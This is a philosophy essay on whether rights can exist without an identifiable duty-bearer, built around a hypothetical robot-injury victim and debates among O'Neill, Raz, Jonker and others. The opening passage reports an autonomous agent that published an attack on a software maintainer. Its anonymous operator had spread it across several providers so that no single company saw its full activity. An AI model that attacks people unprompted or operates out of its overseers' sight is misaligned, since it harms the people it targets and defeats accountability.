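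Some days later, a person claiming to be the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and he did not learn their name. By Shambaugh's account, this person called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did, and had left it running for six days after the attack.

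His duty-bearer, if he has one, is therefore unidentified. The operator's anonymity also makes it hard to tell whether there was a duty to breach. If the operator ordered the attack, this was an ordinary wrong committed with an unusual tool. If the agent attacked unprompted, the operator might still have been careless in writing those instructions or in leaving the agent running for so long. If neither act was careless, which seems unlikely, Shambaugh would be in Ana's position. To find out, someone would have to question the operator and examine the agent's records, which is difficult when the only evidence comes from an anonymous person with every reason to give a favourable account.

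A law requiring operators to pay for any harm their agents cause would give Ana the duty-bearer she lacks. It would not help Shambaugh until someone identified the agent's operator, and for that he would need a record linking each agent to a person.

Neither measure would help if the operator is known but no one can force it to comply. Suppose Ana wins a judgment, but the robot company has no assets or has moved them to a country that won't enforce the judgment. Her claim would be valid, but she would collect nothing. Matthias seems to have become more concerned about this problem. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), almost twenty years after his article, he said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

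## The objection that a right needs a known duty-bearer

Long before delivery robots existed, philosophers were arguing about rights that nobody seemed to have a duty to satisfy. Article 24 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone a right to "periodic holidays with pay". That includes subsistence farmers, who have no employer, and it is hard to say who owes them a holiday. More urgent welfare rights, meaning rights to goods or services such as food, health care or income support, face the same difficulty. Critics argue that these are not really rights unless someone in particular has a duty to provide the goods or services. If that argument works, Ana may not have a right to repair either.

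### Feinberg's manifesto rights

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Joel Feinberg (1970) imagines a world called Nowheresville, whose people are kind and have duties to obey the law and give to charity. But they never claim anything as their due. Motorists stop at red lights because they owe it to the law, not to one another, so after a collision nobody has a grievance, whoever was at fault. A kind operator in Nowheresville might well send Ana 200,000 euros. She would be grateful, but it would not occur to her to complain if the money didn't come. Feinberg thinks that self-respect depends on being able to make claims, so on his view Ana would lack something she needs for self-respect even if she got paid.

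He defines a right as a valid claim against someone. A claim is valid when legal rules or moral principles call for others to recognise it. A person can also have a claim that isn't valid, or isn't valid yet, much as a plaintiff can have a case that deserves a hearing and still lose. Such claims vary in strength, but he says no right is more of a right than another.

Unmet needs give people claims of the weaker sort. Children everywhere need good food and schooling, but where these are scarce, there may be no particular person with a duty to provide them. Strictly speaking, these children then have no right to what they need. Feinberg nevertheless sympathises with those who wrote documents like the Universal Declaration, and allows a special "manifesto sense" of "right" in which a right need not match anyone's duty. In his view, a person in need has a claim "against the world, even if against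 no one in particular". He calls such claims "permanent possibilities of rights". He thinks calling them actual rights is a forgivable exaggeration, because it expresses the conviction that states should treat them as potential rights and make policy accordingly.

Feinberg's account comes closer than anything in Hohfeld to a right against no one, and it explains what Ana's friends might mean by the phrase. But it gives her only a reason in support of a claim, and perhaps a hearing. Feinberg also attributes the missing duty-bearer to scarcity. That explanation is specific to poverty and doesn't fit Ana's case, because scarcity isn't what keeps her from getting her money.

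### O'Neill's argument

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher influenced by Kant, is stricter than Feinberg. Since the 1990s she has pressed what philosophers call the claimability objection, which holds that a right exists only if its holder can tell against whom to claim it. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, finds this the most persuasive objection to a human right to subsistence, and Rettig (2022), in *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*, defends it against recent critics.

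1. A person has a right only if it is sufficiently determinate who has the matching duty.
2. People have human rights simply because they are human, so these rights cannot depend on a promise, a family tie or an institution.
3. Universal liberty rights, such as the right not to be tortured, meet the condition in 1. Everybody has the duty, and anyone can perform it towards the whole of humanity by not torturing people.
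4. Universal welfare rights, such as a right to food, require people to do something. No one can feed all the hungry, so until an institution assigns the work, nothing settles who must feed whom.
5. So there is no universal human right to food. A person gets a right to food only when an institution gives someone the duty to provide it.

A "liberty right" here is a claim to be left alone, not one of Hohfeld's liberties. Feinberg had already defended something like the third premise. He saw nothing paradoxical in owing the same duty to hundreds of millions of people, since he could perform it for all of them at once by minding his own business.

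O'Neill thinks the rich still have a duty to help under the fourth premise, but an *imperfect* one, like the duty to give to charity. They may choose whom to help, and the people they don't help cannot claim that anyone has wronged them.

Most of the controversy concerns the first premise. Tomalty gives two reasons for taking it seriously. First, nobody can judge whether a person is entitled to something without knowing from whom. An employee has a justified claim to a suitable workspace against her employer, but not against her neighbour. Without the employer, there is "merely a consideration in support of a claim". Second, a victim may demand compensation from whoever violated her right, and a right gives some justification for forcing others to respect it. Neither is possible when it is indeterminate who owed the duty. *The Claimability Condition* (2019), an earlier article by Rettig,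 adds that rights are supposed to guide action, and a right without a specified duty-bearer doesn't settle who should act.

These are reasons for thinking that a right needs a *definite* duty-bearer, but not that the right-holder has to know who it is. Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, gives the example of a detective who snoops around someone's home without good reason and is never found out. He has still violated the resident's right to privacy. If claimability required victims to identify the duty-bearer in practice, a wrongdoer could extinguish their rights by hiding well, and Shambaugh would have no right against the agent's anonymous operator. A more sensible requirement is that a fully informed right-holder could name the duty-bearer. O'Neill's objection then threatens only rights that have no duty-bearer, not those whose duty-bearer is unidentified.

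### The replies and what they concede

Several interest theorists, including Raz, reject the first premise and hold that a person can have a right before anyone has settled who owes the duty. Hedahl, in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, notes that some theorists separate claim-rights from directed duties, with the basic positive rights in the UN Charter as an example. This view preserves the right to food, but Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that it changes what a right is. She thinks a right supported only by a weighty interest is best seen as a goal, which "may or may not give rise to specified duties on others", and that it cannot settle what others must do whatever the circumstances. For example, a city with the goal of compensating people like Ana could reasonably spend the money on road repairs instead.

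Kahn (2020) explicitly gives up the claim-right. On her account, human rights are those requirements of a just social structure that have special moral significance and that society should guarantee. Da Silva (2024), in *In defense of claim-rights*, defends the older model against such critics, partly by appealing to the role its supporters want claim-rights to play in classification. In *Human rights as rights*, Cruft finds some reason to resist the temptation to apply the phrase "human rights" to any weighty consideration that concerns individuals, including those that are not rights. The label makes little difference to Ana. If Kahn's approach extended to accidents like hers, she could complain that society is badly arranged, but she would still have nobody to sue.

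Other replies accept the first premise and try to name the duty-bearer. The philosopher Thomas Pogge names first the coercive institutions people live under, and then the people who uphold those institutions. In practice this mostly means a person's own government and fellow citizens. Collins and Rettig both object that such an institution may be unable to help, and that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Rettig's example is Haiti after the earthquake of January 2010, which left nearly two million people homeless and destroyed 15 of the 17 ministry buildings. Pogge's view seems to imply that Haitians lost their right to shelter, or at least anyone to claim it from, when they most needed it.

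One could instead name a much larger party, such as humanity, the affluent or the international community. Collins replies that humanity cannot act because it has no way of making decisions. It would also be false to say that "the affluent" wrong a hungry person when some of them have given more than their share. And a hungry person who wanted to force humanity to act would have to pressure particular people, which means treating the duty as theirs. Defenders of group duties point to cases such as two bystanders who can save a drowning toddler only by working together. They say neither bystander's duty makes sense unless the pair has a duty to save the child. Collins thinks the value of saving the child is enough to explain each bystander's duty, because if one starts, the other will probably join in.

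Collins bases her own proposal on the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that human rights require everyone to give reasonable consideration to what they could do to help. Sen leaves the content of this duty loose, and Collins makes it more precise. For each basic good, such as food or medical care, she proposes that every human being has a claim on every agent that the agent deliberate reasonably about how to further people's access to that good, not treat that person inequitably in doing so, and then carry out whatever measure it concludes it should take for them. An agent should look for measures that it reasonably believes will help and will not be wrong, and choose the best of them. If it cannot rank the best ones, such as tutoring disadvantaged children and paying for a deworming programme, it has to roll a die, because choosing on a whim would disregard the people who lose out. Rolling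 a die removes the discretion that made the duty imperfect, so that each person can claim the same treatment from everyone.

Collins acknowledges that her view has a drawback. It implies that nobody has a human right to food, only a right to other people's proper consideration and to any action that follows from it.

Rettig defends O'Neill by attacking the proposal. He points out that billions of people lack the time, education or information for such deliberation, though he allows that Collins could limit the duty to those who can manage it. He also thinks that a right to food ought to entitle people to more than a procedure. Collins has already agreed that they have no human right to the food itself, so she and Rettig disagree less here than his criticism suggests. His last objection is that nobody can tell whether an agent has complied, because we cannot see into other people's minds.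 This is a real problem with private individuals, but less of one with companies and ministries, which keep minutes and can be made to produce them.

Etinson (2013), in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, argues that O'Neill was wrong to single out welfare rights. Whether someone can claim a right depends on more than who owes the duty, so the objection applies most naturally to abstract rights of any kind. Defendants, for example, know that the court owes them a fair trial, but they cannot tell from the words "fair trial" alone whether that includes a free interpreter. This reply puts welfare rights on the same footing as other abstract rights by broadening the objection, so Etinson also needs to question the first premise, and does. Abstraction would be a problem for Ana too. Even if everyone agreed that the operator owed her "redress", she could not tell whether to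 expect money, an apology or an account of what went wrong.

In a seminar paper, Preda instead says that the convincing version of O'Neill's worry concerns correlativity, because a positive right seems to have no matching duty that one could assign to everyone in the world. She doubts this and concludes that nothing in the concept of a right rules out general positive rights, though they would probably look unlike the welfare rights in international documents. She does not argue that any exist. To illustrate such a right, suppose that each of 50 million adults in Ana's country owed her an equal share of her loss. Ana would have 50 million definite claims, each worth 0.4 cents. These claims would satisfy correlativity, but she would still need a tax office to collect the money.

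In *On subsistence and human rights*, Tomalty (2012) reinterprets the right to subsistence as a right that others not deprive people of access to what they need to live. Everyone can respect that right by refraining, so it passes O'Neill's test, but it gives nothing to a person whom nobody has deprived. Rettig calls the move an ad hoc rescue. In *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, Tomalty (2014) concludes that the right fails on the conventional interpretation, whether its defenders drop the claimability condition or claim to satisfy it, but that an alternative "practical" interpretation could vindicate it. According to Rettig, the practical interpretation follows existing human rights practice, in which people claim the right against states. This seems the most defensible of these positions because it keeps rights connected to duties and recognizes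 the rights that working institutions have already created. It is also compatible with O'Neill's main point, since the institutions provide the duty-bearer.

### Does the objection reach Ana?

O'Neill's argument applies only to rights that are both positive, meaning that they require others to act, and *general*, meaning that they do not depend on a particular relationship. She does not object to *special* rights, which do depend on one. For example, a lender's right to repayment is positive, but the loan determines who owes the money. The table sorts Ana's rights in the same way.

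| Right | What others must do | Who owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be tortured | refrain | everyone |
| To food, before any institution assigns the duty | act | no one in particular |
| Ana's right not to be run down | refrain | everyone, but not the robot |
| Ana's right to repair after a careless accident | act | whoever was careless |
| Ana's right to repair when everyone took care | act | unsettled |

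Ana's primary right is a liberty right in O'Neill's sense and easily passes the test. But the robot owes her nothing, since existing law, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes, treats AI like any other object that can cause harm. When people did all the steering, a duty on every person covered almost everything that might turn into her path. It does not cover the growing share of traffic that steers itself.

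It does not follow that Ana must accept the gap in her protection. Tomalty counts a duty as negative if a person can fulfil it by omission alone. A duty not to send out a robot that injures Ana is negative by that definition, because anyone can fulfil it by sending out no robots. So even a strict primary right, one that binds careful operators as well as careless ones, would have definite duty-bearers before any institution became involved. Passing O'Neill's test doesn't show that Ana has such a right. Perhaps it would burden useful activities too heavily. But anyone who denies that she has it must argue about what people may fairly do to one another on a pavement, because the right would not lack duty-bearers.

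The objection is stronger against the remedial right. If the operator had neglected the brakes, that wrong would have created a relationship between it and Ana, and she would have an ordinary special right to be paid. Without a wrong, her position begins to look like that of a hungry person in a country with no food programme. She needs medical care and an income, nobody has the duty to provide them, and an institution could change that by giving someone the duty.

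If Ana's claim were only what this resemblance suggests, she could expect rather little. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) applies the reasoning behind welfare rights to advanced technology, citing the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that "waves of duty" spread outward until they reach those most able to help, who may be the custodians of the technology. But it treats the resulting duties as imperfect. A wealthy robot developer could therefore hear Ana out, decide to spend its money on malaria nets, and still have done its duty. Collins's account would give her more, because it covers medical care. The operator would owe her fair consideration and a true explanation of how it reached its decision. It would also wrong her if it concluded that it should pay for her treatment and then didn't. But her neighbour with the virus could demand the same.

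Ana's claim also only partly resembles a hungry person's. If she had a million euros in the bank, she could pay for her own treatment, and a claim based on need would disappear. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* similarly holds that human-rights claims to technology end once people's rights are met. Yet most people would think Ana's case against the operator no weaker than before. She wants her loss repaired, and the size of that loss does not depend on her savings.

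The fourth premise of O'Neill's argument also fits her case badly. It relies on the fact that nobody can feed everyone who is hungry. The robots injure only one person a year, so the operator can probably pay every victim in full. If it can't pay because it deliberately kept too little money, its inability doesn't count against its obligation. Rettig quotes O'Neill as holding that incapacity counts against an obligation "except where the lack is chosen".

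A defender of the objection can correctly reply that a short list of possible payers is still not a duty-bearer. If the developer and the operator could each afford to pay, and nothing singles out one of them, Ana has no claim against either. But this problem is much smaller than the one about hunger. Rettig doubts that collective duties to reform the global order can guide anyone, because no individual can find out what everybody else is doing. Two companies with a contract between them can ask each other. A rule could also make each company liable for the whole sum until one has paid, whereas no comparable rule would make one person responsible for world hunger.

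These companies' own choices also give us a reason to look at them before anyone else. The operator chose to put robots on the pavement, while a passer-by who hears about a distant famine usually did nothing to cause it. (Pogge would dispute the "usually", since he thinks that the global institutions which rich countries uphold predictably keep people poor.) The operator's choice breached no duty, but it connects the operator to Ana's loss in a way that ability to pay does not, whereas no similar choice connects anyone to her neighbour's virus.

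As in Tomalty's workspace example, it matters who is being asked. It may be reasonable to demand 200,000 euros from a company that runs ten thousand robots but quite unreasonable to demand it from the man who ordered his dinner. Until someone shows that a particular party should pay, Ana has what Tomalty calls a consideration in support of a claim, but not yet a claim. A defender of the right to food would have to make that case against everyone in the world, whereas Ana's lawyer needs to make it against only one of a handful of parties.

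## Rights that exist before anyone is assigned the duty

For O'Neill and Tomalty, Ana has no right to repair until someone shows who owes it to her. Joseph Raz thinks a right can be the reason someone acquires a duty, so people may know about the right while they are still arguing over who should bear the duty. If he is correct, Ana's friends may be entitled to speak of her right before they can name anyone who owes her money.

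### Raz's dynamic view

According to Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person capable of having rights has one if and only if, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is "a sufficient reason" for placing a duty on somebody else. Rights are therefore the *grounds* of duties. "Children have a right to education" implies that there is a duty to educate children, but the duty doesn't imply the right. A country might impose that duty only because its employers want workers who can read. Someone who asserts the right adds that the duty rests on the children's own interests.

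Nobody can draw up a complete list of the duties a right involves, because the same interest can justify new duties when circumstances change. Raz calls this the dynamic aspect of rights. The right to political participation, for example, is not new, but he thinks it justifies a duty on governments to publish their plans before deciding on them, and their reasons afterwards, only in modern states with their enormous bureaucracies.

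Who bears the duty can also be left open. A person may know that every child has a right to education without having a view on whether the duty falls first on the parents or on the community. Raz holds that this person understands the right but does not know everything it implies. Learning the rest requires further principles about who is responsible for what.

Ana's case seems to fit this view. People have long had a right not to be injured by others, and that right has grounded duties to control a horse and, later, to maintain a car's brakes. Now that machines steer themselves along pavements, perhaps the same interest in not being injured justifies a duty to pay for injuries that care could not have prevented.

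But Raz offers her less than this suggests. He separates *knowing* that a right exists from knowing who bears the duty, and does not say that a right can exist when nobody could bear it. Where the opposing considerations are so strong that "no one could justifiably be held to be obligated", he concludes that there is no right. So anyone who wants to use his method to establish Ana's right to repair must first show that it would be justifiable to make at least one party pay. The figure of 20 euros per robot per year suggests that this is possible. Still, a lawyer who had shown it would already have done much of the work of naming a duty-bearer. (*Raz's Definition of a Right* describes him as equivocal on whether every right entails a duty.)

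Raz also limits how his view can be used in court. When he was writing, English law recognised a right to political participation but put the government under no legal duty to publish its plans. He thought the right gave Parliament and the courts a reason to create that duty, but did not mean that the duty was already part of the law. Similarly, Ana could argue that the law's existing protection of her body supports a rule requiring payment without fault, but she would be asking the judge to make new law.

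Some critics think the method produces rights too easily. Preda observes that philosophers have used it to argue for many rights, including a right to be loved. Nobody can love on demand, but Ana's interest is at least in something that one party can give another.

### Waves of duty and loose obligations

Jeremy Waldron's *Rights in Conflict* (1989) develops Raz's idea by describing successive "waves of duty". The right not to be tortured grounds a duty not to torture people, as well as duties to teach people that torture is wrong and to watch for situations that make it likely. If torture happens, officials must find the culprits, bring them to justice and set up safeguards. If the officials fail, others acquire duties to investigate and enforce.

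Ana's accident might involve a similar series of duties. The developer had to test the robot and the operator had to maintain it. Once it had injured someone, the authority that licensed it might have had to find out why it turned, and if the inquiry found no fault, the legislature might have to decide who pays. This is a good answer to an operator who argues that, because it took care, Ana's right imposes no further duties on anyone. However, the later duties in Waldron's example mostly fall on officials whose jobs already include investigating crimes. No one yet has the job of paying Ana, and the earlier duties don't determine who should.

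Amartya Sen (2004) defends duties that are real but inexact against critics who accept human rights in general but exclude economic and social rights. One of their usual complaints is that nobody in particular has the duty to fulfil these rights. Part of Sen's answer draws on the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers at the time reported that dozens of neighbours watched the attack and did nothing, though later research showed that this was greatly exaggerated. On Sen's analysis, the killer violated her right and breached a perfect duty, which specifies exactly what a person must not do, while the neighbours breached an imperfect duty to give reasonable help. Unlike O'Neill, Sen counts imperfect duties among those that human rights generate.

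The example is persuasive partly because calling the police was the one obvious thing each neighbour could have done. Likewise, people who see the robot hit Ana ought to call an ambulance, and if they all walk on, it is fair to blame every one of them. But if a thousand people each reasonably consider whether to help with her hospital bills and decide that their money will do more good elsewhere, the bills stay unpaid and it is hard to say which of them has breached the duty.

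### The heir and the missing executor

Raz's examples are mostly moral and political. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick found one in a statute, the Succession (Scotland) Act 1964. If a parent dies without a will, the Act gives the surviving children "right to the whole" of the intestate estate, meaning what remains after prior claims such as those of a surviving spouse. Suppose a widower dies on 1 March, leaving one daughter and no will, and a court appoints an executor on 1 June.

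1. On 1 March the daughter's right vests, which means that it becomes hers.
2. The person who has to hand over the estate is the executor. As the European Land Registry Association explains in *Closest equivalent rights and adaptation*, the heir can take her right only against the executor, who cannot act before obtaining formal confirmation.
3. From March to June there is no executor, and the father is dead.
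4. So for three months she has a right to the estate although nobody has a duty to give it to her.

MacCormick concluded that a right can exist before its duty. He could also show that the right has effects in the meantime. When a court chooses an executor for a solvent estate, it prefers someone with a right in the estate, so the daughter's right helps determine who will bear the duty. Since she is the only heir, she may well become the executor herself.

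Kramer replies that the daughter does have an ordinary claim-right during those months, since everyone owes her a duty not to interfere with the distribution of the estate. This is true, but it seems incomplete, because she also expects somebody to transfer the house to her. The same reply would help Ana even less, because a duty not to interfere with a payment is of little use to her when nobody has to make one.

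One could also say, in Hohfeld's terms, that during the three months the daughter has a power to ask the court for an executor, and the court is subject to that power. Hardly anyone worries about heirs in her position because an estate is waiting, the law has defined the executor's job, and a court will fill the vacancy when asked. Ana has no fund, no legally defined role for someone to fill and no court to apply to, so comparing her to the heir makes her position look stronger than it is.

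### Matching an abstract right with an abstract duty

In *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, Jonker (2023) argues that neither Raz nor MacCormick has refuted correlativity, because both compare an abstract right with a concrete duty. The right and the duty match when both are described at the same level of abstraction. He distinguishes three kinds of abstraction.

| Kind | What it leaves open | Example of a right | Matching duty |
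|---|---|---|---|
| General | which of many actions are at issue | to personal security | to do everything that her security requires |
| Unspecified | what the right requires in a given society | to political participation | to do whatever makes participation possible |
| Indefinite | who one of the parties is | that someone distribute the estate | of whoever becomes executor, to distribute it |

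Jonker also explains why the match is easy to miss. Campaigners and the drafters of constitutions like to name rights with broad nouns such as "security". People who have duties want to know exactly what they must do, so they describe duties in detail. This difference in wording comes from habits of speech, so it isn't evidence about rights themselves.

Jonker's best example has an unknown right-holder. A country gives nobody outside its borders legal standing to sue, and a man sets a trap on the border. Until someone crosses, no particular foreigner has a legal right against him, yet he surely has a legal duty not to injure people who cross. Jonker's solution is that the man owes the duty to *whoever crosses the border*, and this indefinite person has the matching right. Ana was in a similar position on the morning of the accident. The operator had never heard of her, but it owed a duty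 of care to whoever might be in the robot's path.

After the accident, the party who owes the duty is indefinite. One could say that Ana has a claim-right to repair against *whoever acquires the duty to repair her loss*. This preserves correlativity, since the right and the duty are equally abstract, and it gives a coherent meaning to what her friends say. It also answers the quick objection that a right without a named debtor is nonsense.

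But it does not refute the argument that she has no claim against anyone. Jonker concedes that statements about "whoever" may be just another way of writing conditional statements. Let *A(x)* mean that *x* acquires the duty by some future assignment, and let *D(x)* mean, as before, that *x* owes Ana repair. The abstract duty then means that, for every *x*, if *A(x)* were true, *D(x)* would be true. That can hold even if no one owes Ana repair (*∀x ¬D(x)*), just as a prize can belong to whoever finishes the race when nobody has finished it. So Ana can have the abstract claim-right although the developer, the operator and everyone else are at liberty not to pay her.

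Jonker replies to the charge that such rights are pointless by arguing that an indefinite right focuses the duty-bearer's mind on the person to whom he will be accountable. A man can refrain from setting a trap for the sake of travellers who never arrive, just as we lock our doors against thieves who never come. This reply works better for Jonker's trap than for Ana's case, because it requires an actual person who is deciding what to do. If the duty-bearer is the indefinite party, there is nobody whose mind the right can focus, and the operator can agree entirely with the sentence about "whoever acquires the duty" without doing anything.

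The amount is unsettled too. According to Jonker, Kramer holds that an unspecified entitlement never strictly entails a specified one, because getting from the first to the second requires more facts. "Repair" could mean 200,000 euros at once, a monthly payment or treatment at a public hospital. Ana needs the money before her next bill arrives, but she cannot sue on an abstract right or borrow against it.

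### Whether to keep the claim-right

Jonker's defence assumes that the idea of a claim-right is worth keeping. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, doubts that moral philosophers have much use for it. She wants a definition to pick out one distinctive moral position and to fit the central things people say about rights, and argues that none can do both.

Valentini imagines a society that uses the word "spife" for both spoons and knives. A diner who asks for a spife may get the wrong one, so the society would do better with two words. She thinks "claim-right" is similarly ambiguous. The term always concerns people's powers in relation to others' duties, such as the power to demand performance or seek compensation. But sometimes it refers to the *justification* for giving someone such powers, and sometimes to the *status* of having them. Children's interests justify powers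 to insist on their education, but adults hold those powers. Valentini has the power to stop people taking an ugly ornament that her cousin gave her. Her own interest in the ornament is too slight to justify that power, but everyone's interest in a working system of property does justify it.

This ambiguity accounts for much of the confusion about Ana. "Ana has a right to 200,000 euros" may mean that her interests justify giving her the power to demand the money, or that she has that power now. The first could well be true, but the second is false on the facts of the case. Valentini suggests that philosophers might drop the term "right" and say which they mean, or keep it as a loose umbrella term, as "cutlery" covers spoons and knives. She does not choose between the two, and she does not propose changing the law's technical use of the term.

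Kahn gives up the claim-right model for human rights in particular, and her reasons are more practical. If each person's claim were against her own government, many governments could not meet it. In 2016, 22 countries had a national income of less than 2,000 dollars per person, and research she cites suggests that only a quarter of countries collect taxes effectively. Requiring poor states merely to make progress would give people in rich countries a right to health care but people in poor ones only a right to efforts towards it, which Kahn finds incompatible with equal human rights.

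Her alternative is a system of *collectivization duties*. Everyone who reasonably can must respond to what others are doing in ways meant to build or reform institutions that will guarantee each person's rights. People living under a government that persecutes activists may be excused. By her definition, institutions guarantee a right when they avoid depriving people of what it entitles them to, protect them from others who would, and reliably ensure that they have it.

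Kahn denies that these duties correspond to anyone's claim-right, for two reasons. First, a person has a right to the guarantee itself, and other people's efforts are not a guarantee. Second, no single person's right is enough to justify everyone's duty to build institutions; that duty rests on everyone's rights taken together. She accepts that a social structure may therefore "violate" human rights without any one party being to blame.

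Da Silva objects that this loses the individual's own complaint. A right is supposed to let a particular person say that someone has wronged *her*. He finds it hard to see how one resident could say this about the absence of a public health programme, but natural for her to say it when she cannot get a vaccine she needs. The complaint remains hers even if supplying the vaccine would take a whole programme. On his model, the duty-bearer owes the right-holder some action. If it fails to perform that action, it wrongs her and then owes her an explanation or compensation, and it wrongs her again if it provides neither. He also thinks Kahn is selective about human rights practice, since allowing poor states to make gradual progress is an established part of it.

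Da Silva argues that Valentini asks too much of a definition. Claim-rights classify moral relations, and a classification doesn't have to explain what justifies each relation. Children can be right-holders even if an adult has to press the complaint for them.

Da Silva is more convincing about complaints, at least in Ana's case. She wants somebody to answer to her, and a general duty to improve society would not provide that. Kahn's main reason for abandoning claim-rights also doesn't apply, because a government that licenses ten thousand delivery robots can presumably afford 200,000 euros a year. But Valentini's distinction is useful even to people who keep the term, since it stops them from moving from "she ought to have a claim" to "she has one" without noticing.

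It is easy to make a similar mistake with Da Silva's model, which allows a right to match a class of possible duty-bearers, provided that at least one member is bound to act for the right-holder. Ana can name the developer, the operator, an insurer and the state as possible duty-bearers. If at least one of them is already bound, then someone does owe her repair and merely hasn't been identified. If all four are only eligible to be bound, nobody owes her repair. She also can't rely on the duty to compensate that follows a breach, because nobody in her case breached a duty. Valentini agrees that there are no claim-rights without duty-bearers, but adds that a state can be one.

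### Four readings of Ana's position

The claim that Ana has a right to repair can mean several things, and a good way to separate them is to ask who would wrong her by doing nothing. Jonker defends the principle behind this test, which is that a person has a right against a party exactly when that party wrongs her by inappropriately failing to do what the right requires. He names the principle after Jeremy Bentham but does not claim that Bentham was its source.

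Nicolas Cornell disputes the principle. In one of his cases, which Jonker discusses, a man lies to a customer, saying that a bridge is open. A colleague overhears him and later, during an asthma attack, loses time on the way to hospital because the bridge is closed. Cornell thinks the liar wronged her, although she had no right that he tell the customer the truth. Jonker answers that anyone who might foreseeably rely on the lie had a right against it. Cornell's view would not help Ana, because he too thinks that a person can be wronged only if somebody's right has been violated, and nobody's right was violated in her accident.

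| Reading | What Ana has | Who would wrong her by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No right | a loss | no one |
| Justified interest | a good reason for giving her a claim | no one, though a legislature that ignored the reason might govern badly |
| Abstract claim-right | a claim against whoever acquires the duty | no one yet; later, the party that acquires the duty and doesn't pay |
| Claim-right to an assignment | a claim that an institution be created, or an existing one used, to give someone the duty | the legislature or other body that owes her this |

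**No right.** Valentini (2017) argues in *There are no natural rights* that all moral rights depend on norms people have actually established, by law or convention, although some natural duties exist without them. If so, a pedestrian who stepped over Ana and walked on might do wrong without violating any of her rights. The view is less harsh than it sounds, because a convention could give Ana a right without any legislation. For example, if robot companies had a settled practice of paying the people their machines injure, she might have a right to payment.

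Most people who say that victims of autonomous systems have a right to compensation probably mean that the victims have a justified interest in it. They are arguing for a change in the law. Valentini thinks that the vagueness of rights language helps in politics, since people can agree that a group needs protection and negotiate the details later. Ana's friends could honestly campaign on the basis of her justified interest, but they could not accuse the operator of withholding what it owes her.

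The value of an abstract claim-right depends on later events. Suppose parliament passes a law next year that makes operators pay for blameless injuries. If the law covers past accidents, the operator acquires the duty and will wrong Ana if it refuses to pay. If the law covers only future accidents, no one ever acquires the duty to her, and her abstract right will never have been a right against anybody. On this reading, she could not complain about that, because a duty that falls on *whoever acquires it* does not require anyone to ensure that somebody acquires it.

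**A claim-right to an assignment.** This reading supplies what the abstract claim-right lacks. Sen suggested something similar in an essay on hunger, using "metaright" for a right to policies that genuinely aim to make some other right achievable. Boot, in *Judging Human Rights by their Duties*, asks whether Kant's duty to establish a condition that secures everyone's rights could include a duty to set up a scheme, such as a welfare state, that pairs each right-holder with a duty-bearer. Kahn also proposes duties to build institutions, but her proposal is not a version of this reading because she denies that those duties are owed to the individual as the counterpart of that person's right.

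The claim is addressed to the legislature if a working one exists. Without one, the duty would fall on everybody who might help to create it, and O'Neill's objection would return. The claim is also modest, because the legislature could satisfy it by choosing the operator, the developer or the state itself, and Ana would have no right to a particular choice. But she would have to insist that the law cover past accidents, because otherwise she could win the argument and still not be paid.

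A right can have practical consequences before anyone is assigned the duty to fulfil it. A 1980 European directive required member states to set up institutions that would guarantee unpaid wages when an employer became insolvent. Italy failed to do so, and Andrea Francovich and other workers sued. In *Francovich v Italy* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that the directive made it sufficiently clear who was entitled to the guarantee and what it covered, but not who had to pay, since each state could decide how to organise and finance its institution. The workers therefore could not enforce the guarantee itself. But the Court also held that a state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement such a directive, so Italy could be liable to the workers even though it had not assigned anyone to pay the guarantee.

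Francovich could cite a directive that already required Italy to act, but Ana has no such law. To show that the legislature would wrong her by doing nothing, she needs a reason why an injury it did not cause gives it a duty to *her*, in addition to its general duty to make good laws.

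## Obligations that start from the person harmed

Ana still needs a reason why her injury should give anyone a duty to her in particular. Most theories of responsibility look for one in the conduct of the party who might owe the duty, such as what it chose, foresaw or neglected. A patient-centred account starts with the person acted upon, whom philosophers call the "patient" whether or not she is ill. This approach seems promising for Ana because nobody was at fault in her case.

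### Rights not to be used or harmed

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In the stock example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Agent-centred deontologists explain why she must not do so by pointing to a duty that concerns her own acts and intentions. The patient-centred explanation starts from the visitor:

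1. A person's body, labour and talents are not a resource for other people's projects.
2. So anyone who uses them without that person's consent wrongs that person, however much good comes of it.
3. So everyone has a duty to each person not to use that person in this way, and the surgeon must not kill the visitor.

This also explains why many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The trolley kills the one, but the bystander doesn't *use* him, because the five would have been just as safe if the side track had been empty. By the same test, nobody used Ana. She was in the robot's way, and the delivery would have gone better if she had stayed at home. (If the developer had put half-trained robots on the pavement in order to learn from their collisions, pedestrians would have been serving as test equipment, and Ana would have a much better case.)

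A right not to be *harmed* covers more. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended what she called the Harm Thesis. As Lewinsohn (2024) describes it in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, an agent infringes the claim of anyone they harm, even if they were not at fault. On this view, if the operator harmed Ana, it infringed her claim, and that might be enough to make it owe her repair.

But it is not obvious that the operator harmed Ana. If the robot did, there was nobody for the right to constrain. In her work on self-defence, Thomson allowed that someone who threatens another person without acting at all can still violate that person's rights. Jeff McMahan made a similar point against her, objecting that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right because neither can be subject to a moral constraint. Even a right that rests entirely on facts about Ana constrains only agents who can respect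 it. One can plausibly answer that the operator harmed her *by means of* the robot, but that answer relies on the operator having sent the robot out, and no longer just on Ana's situation.

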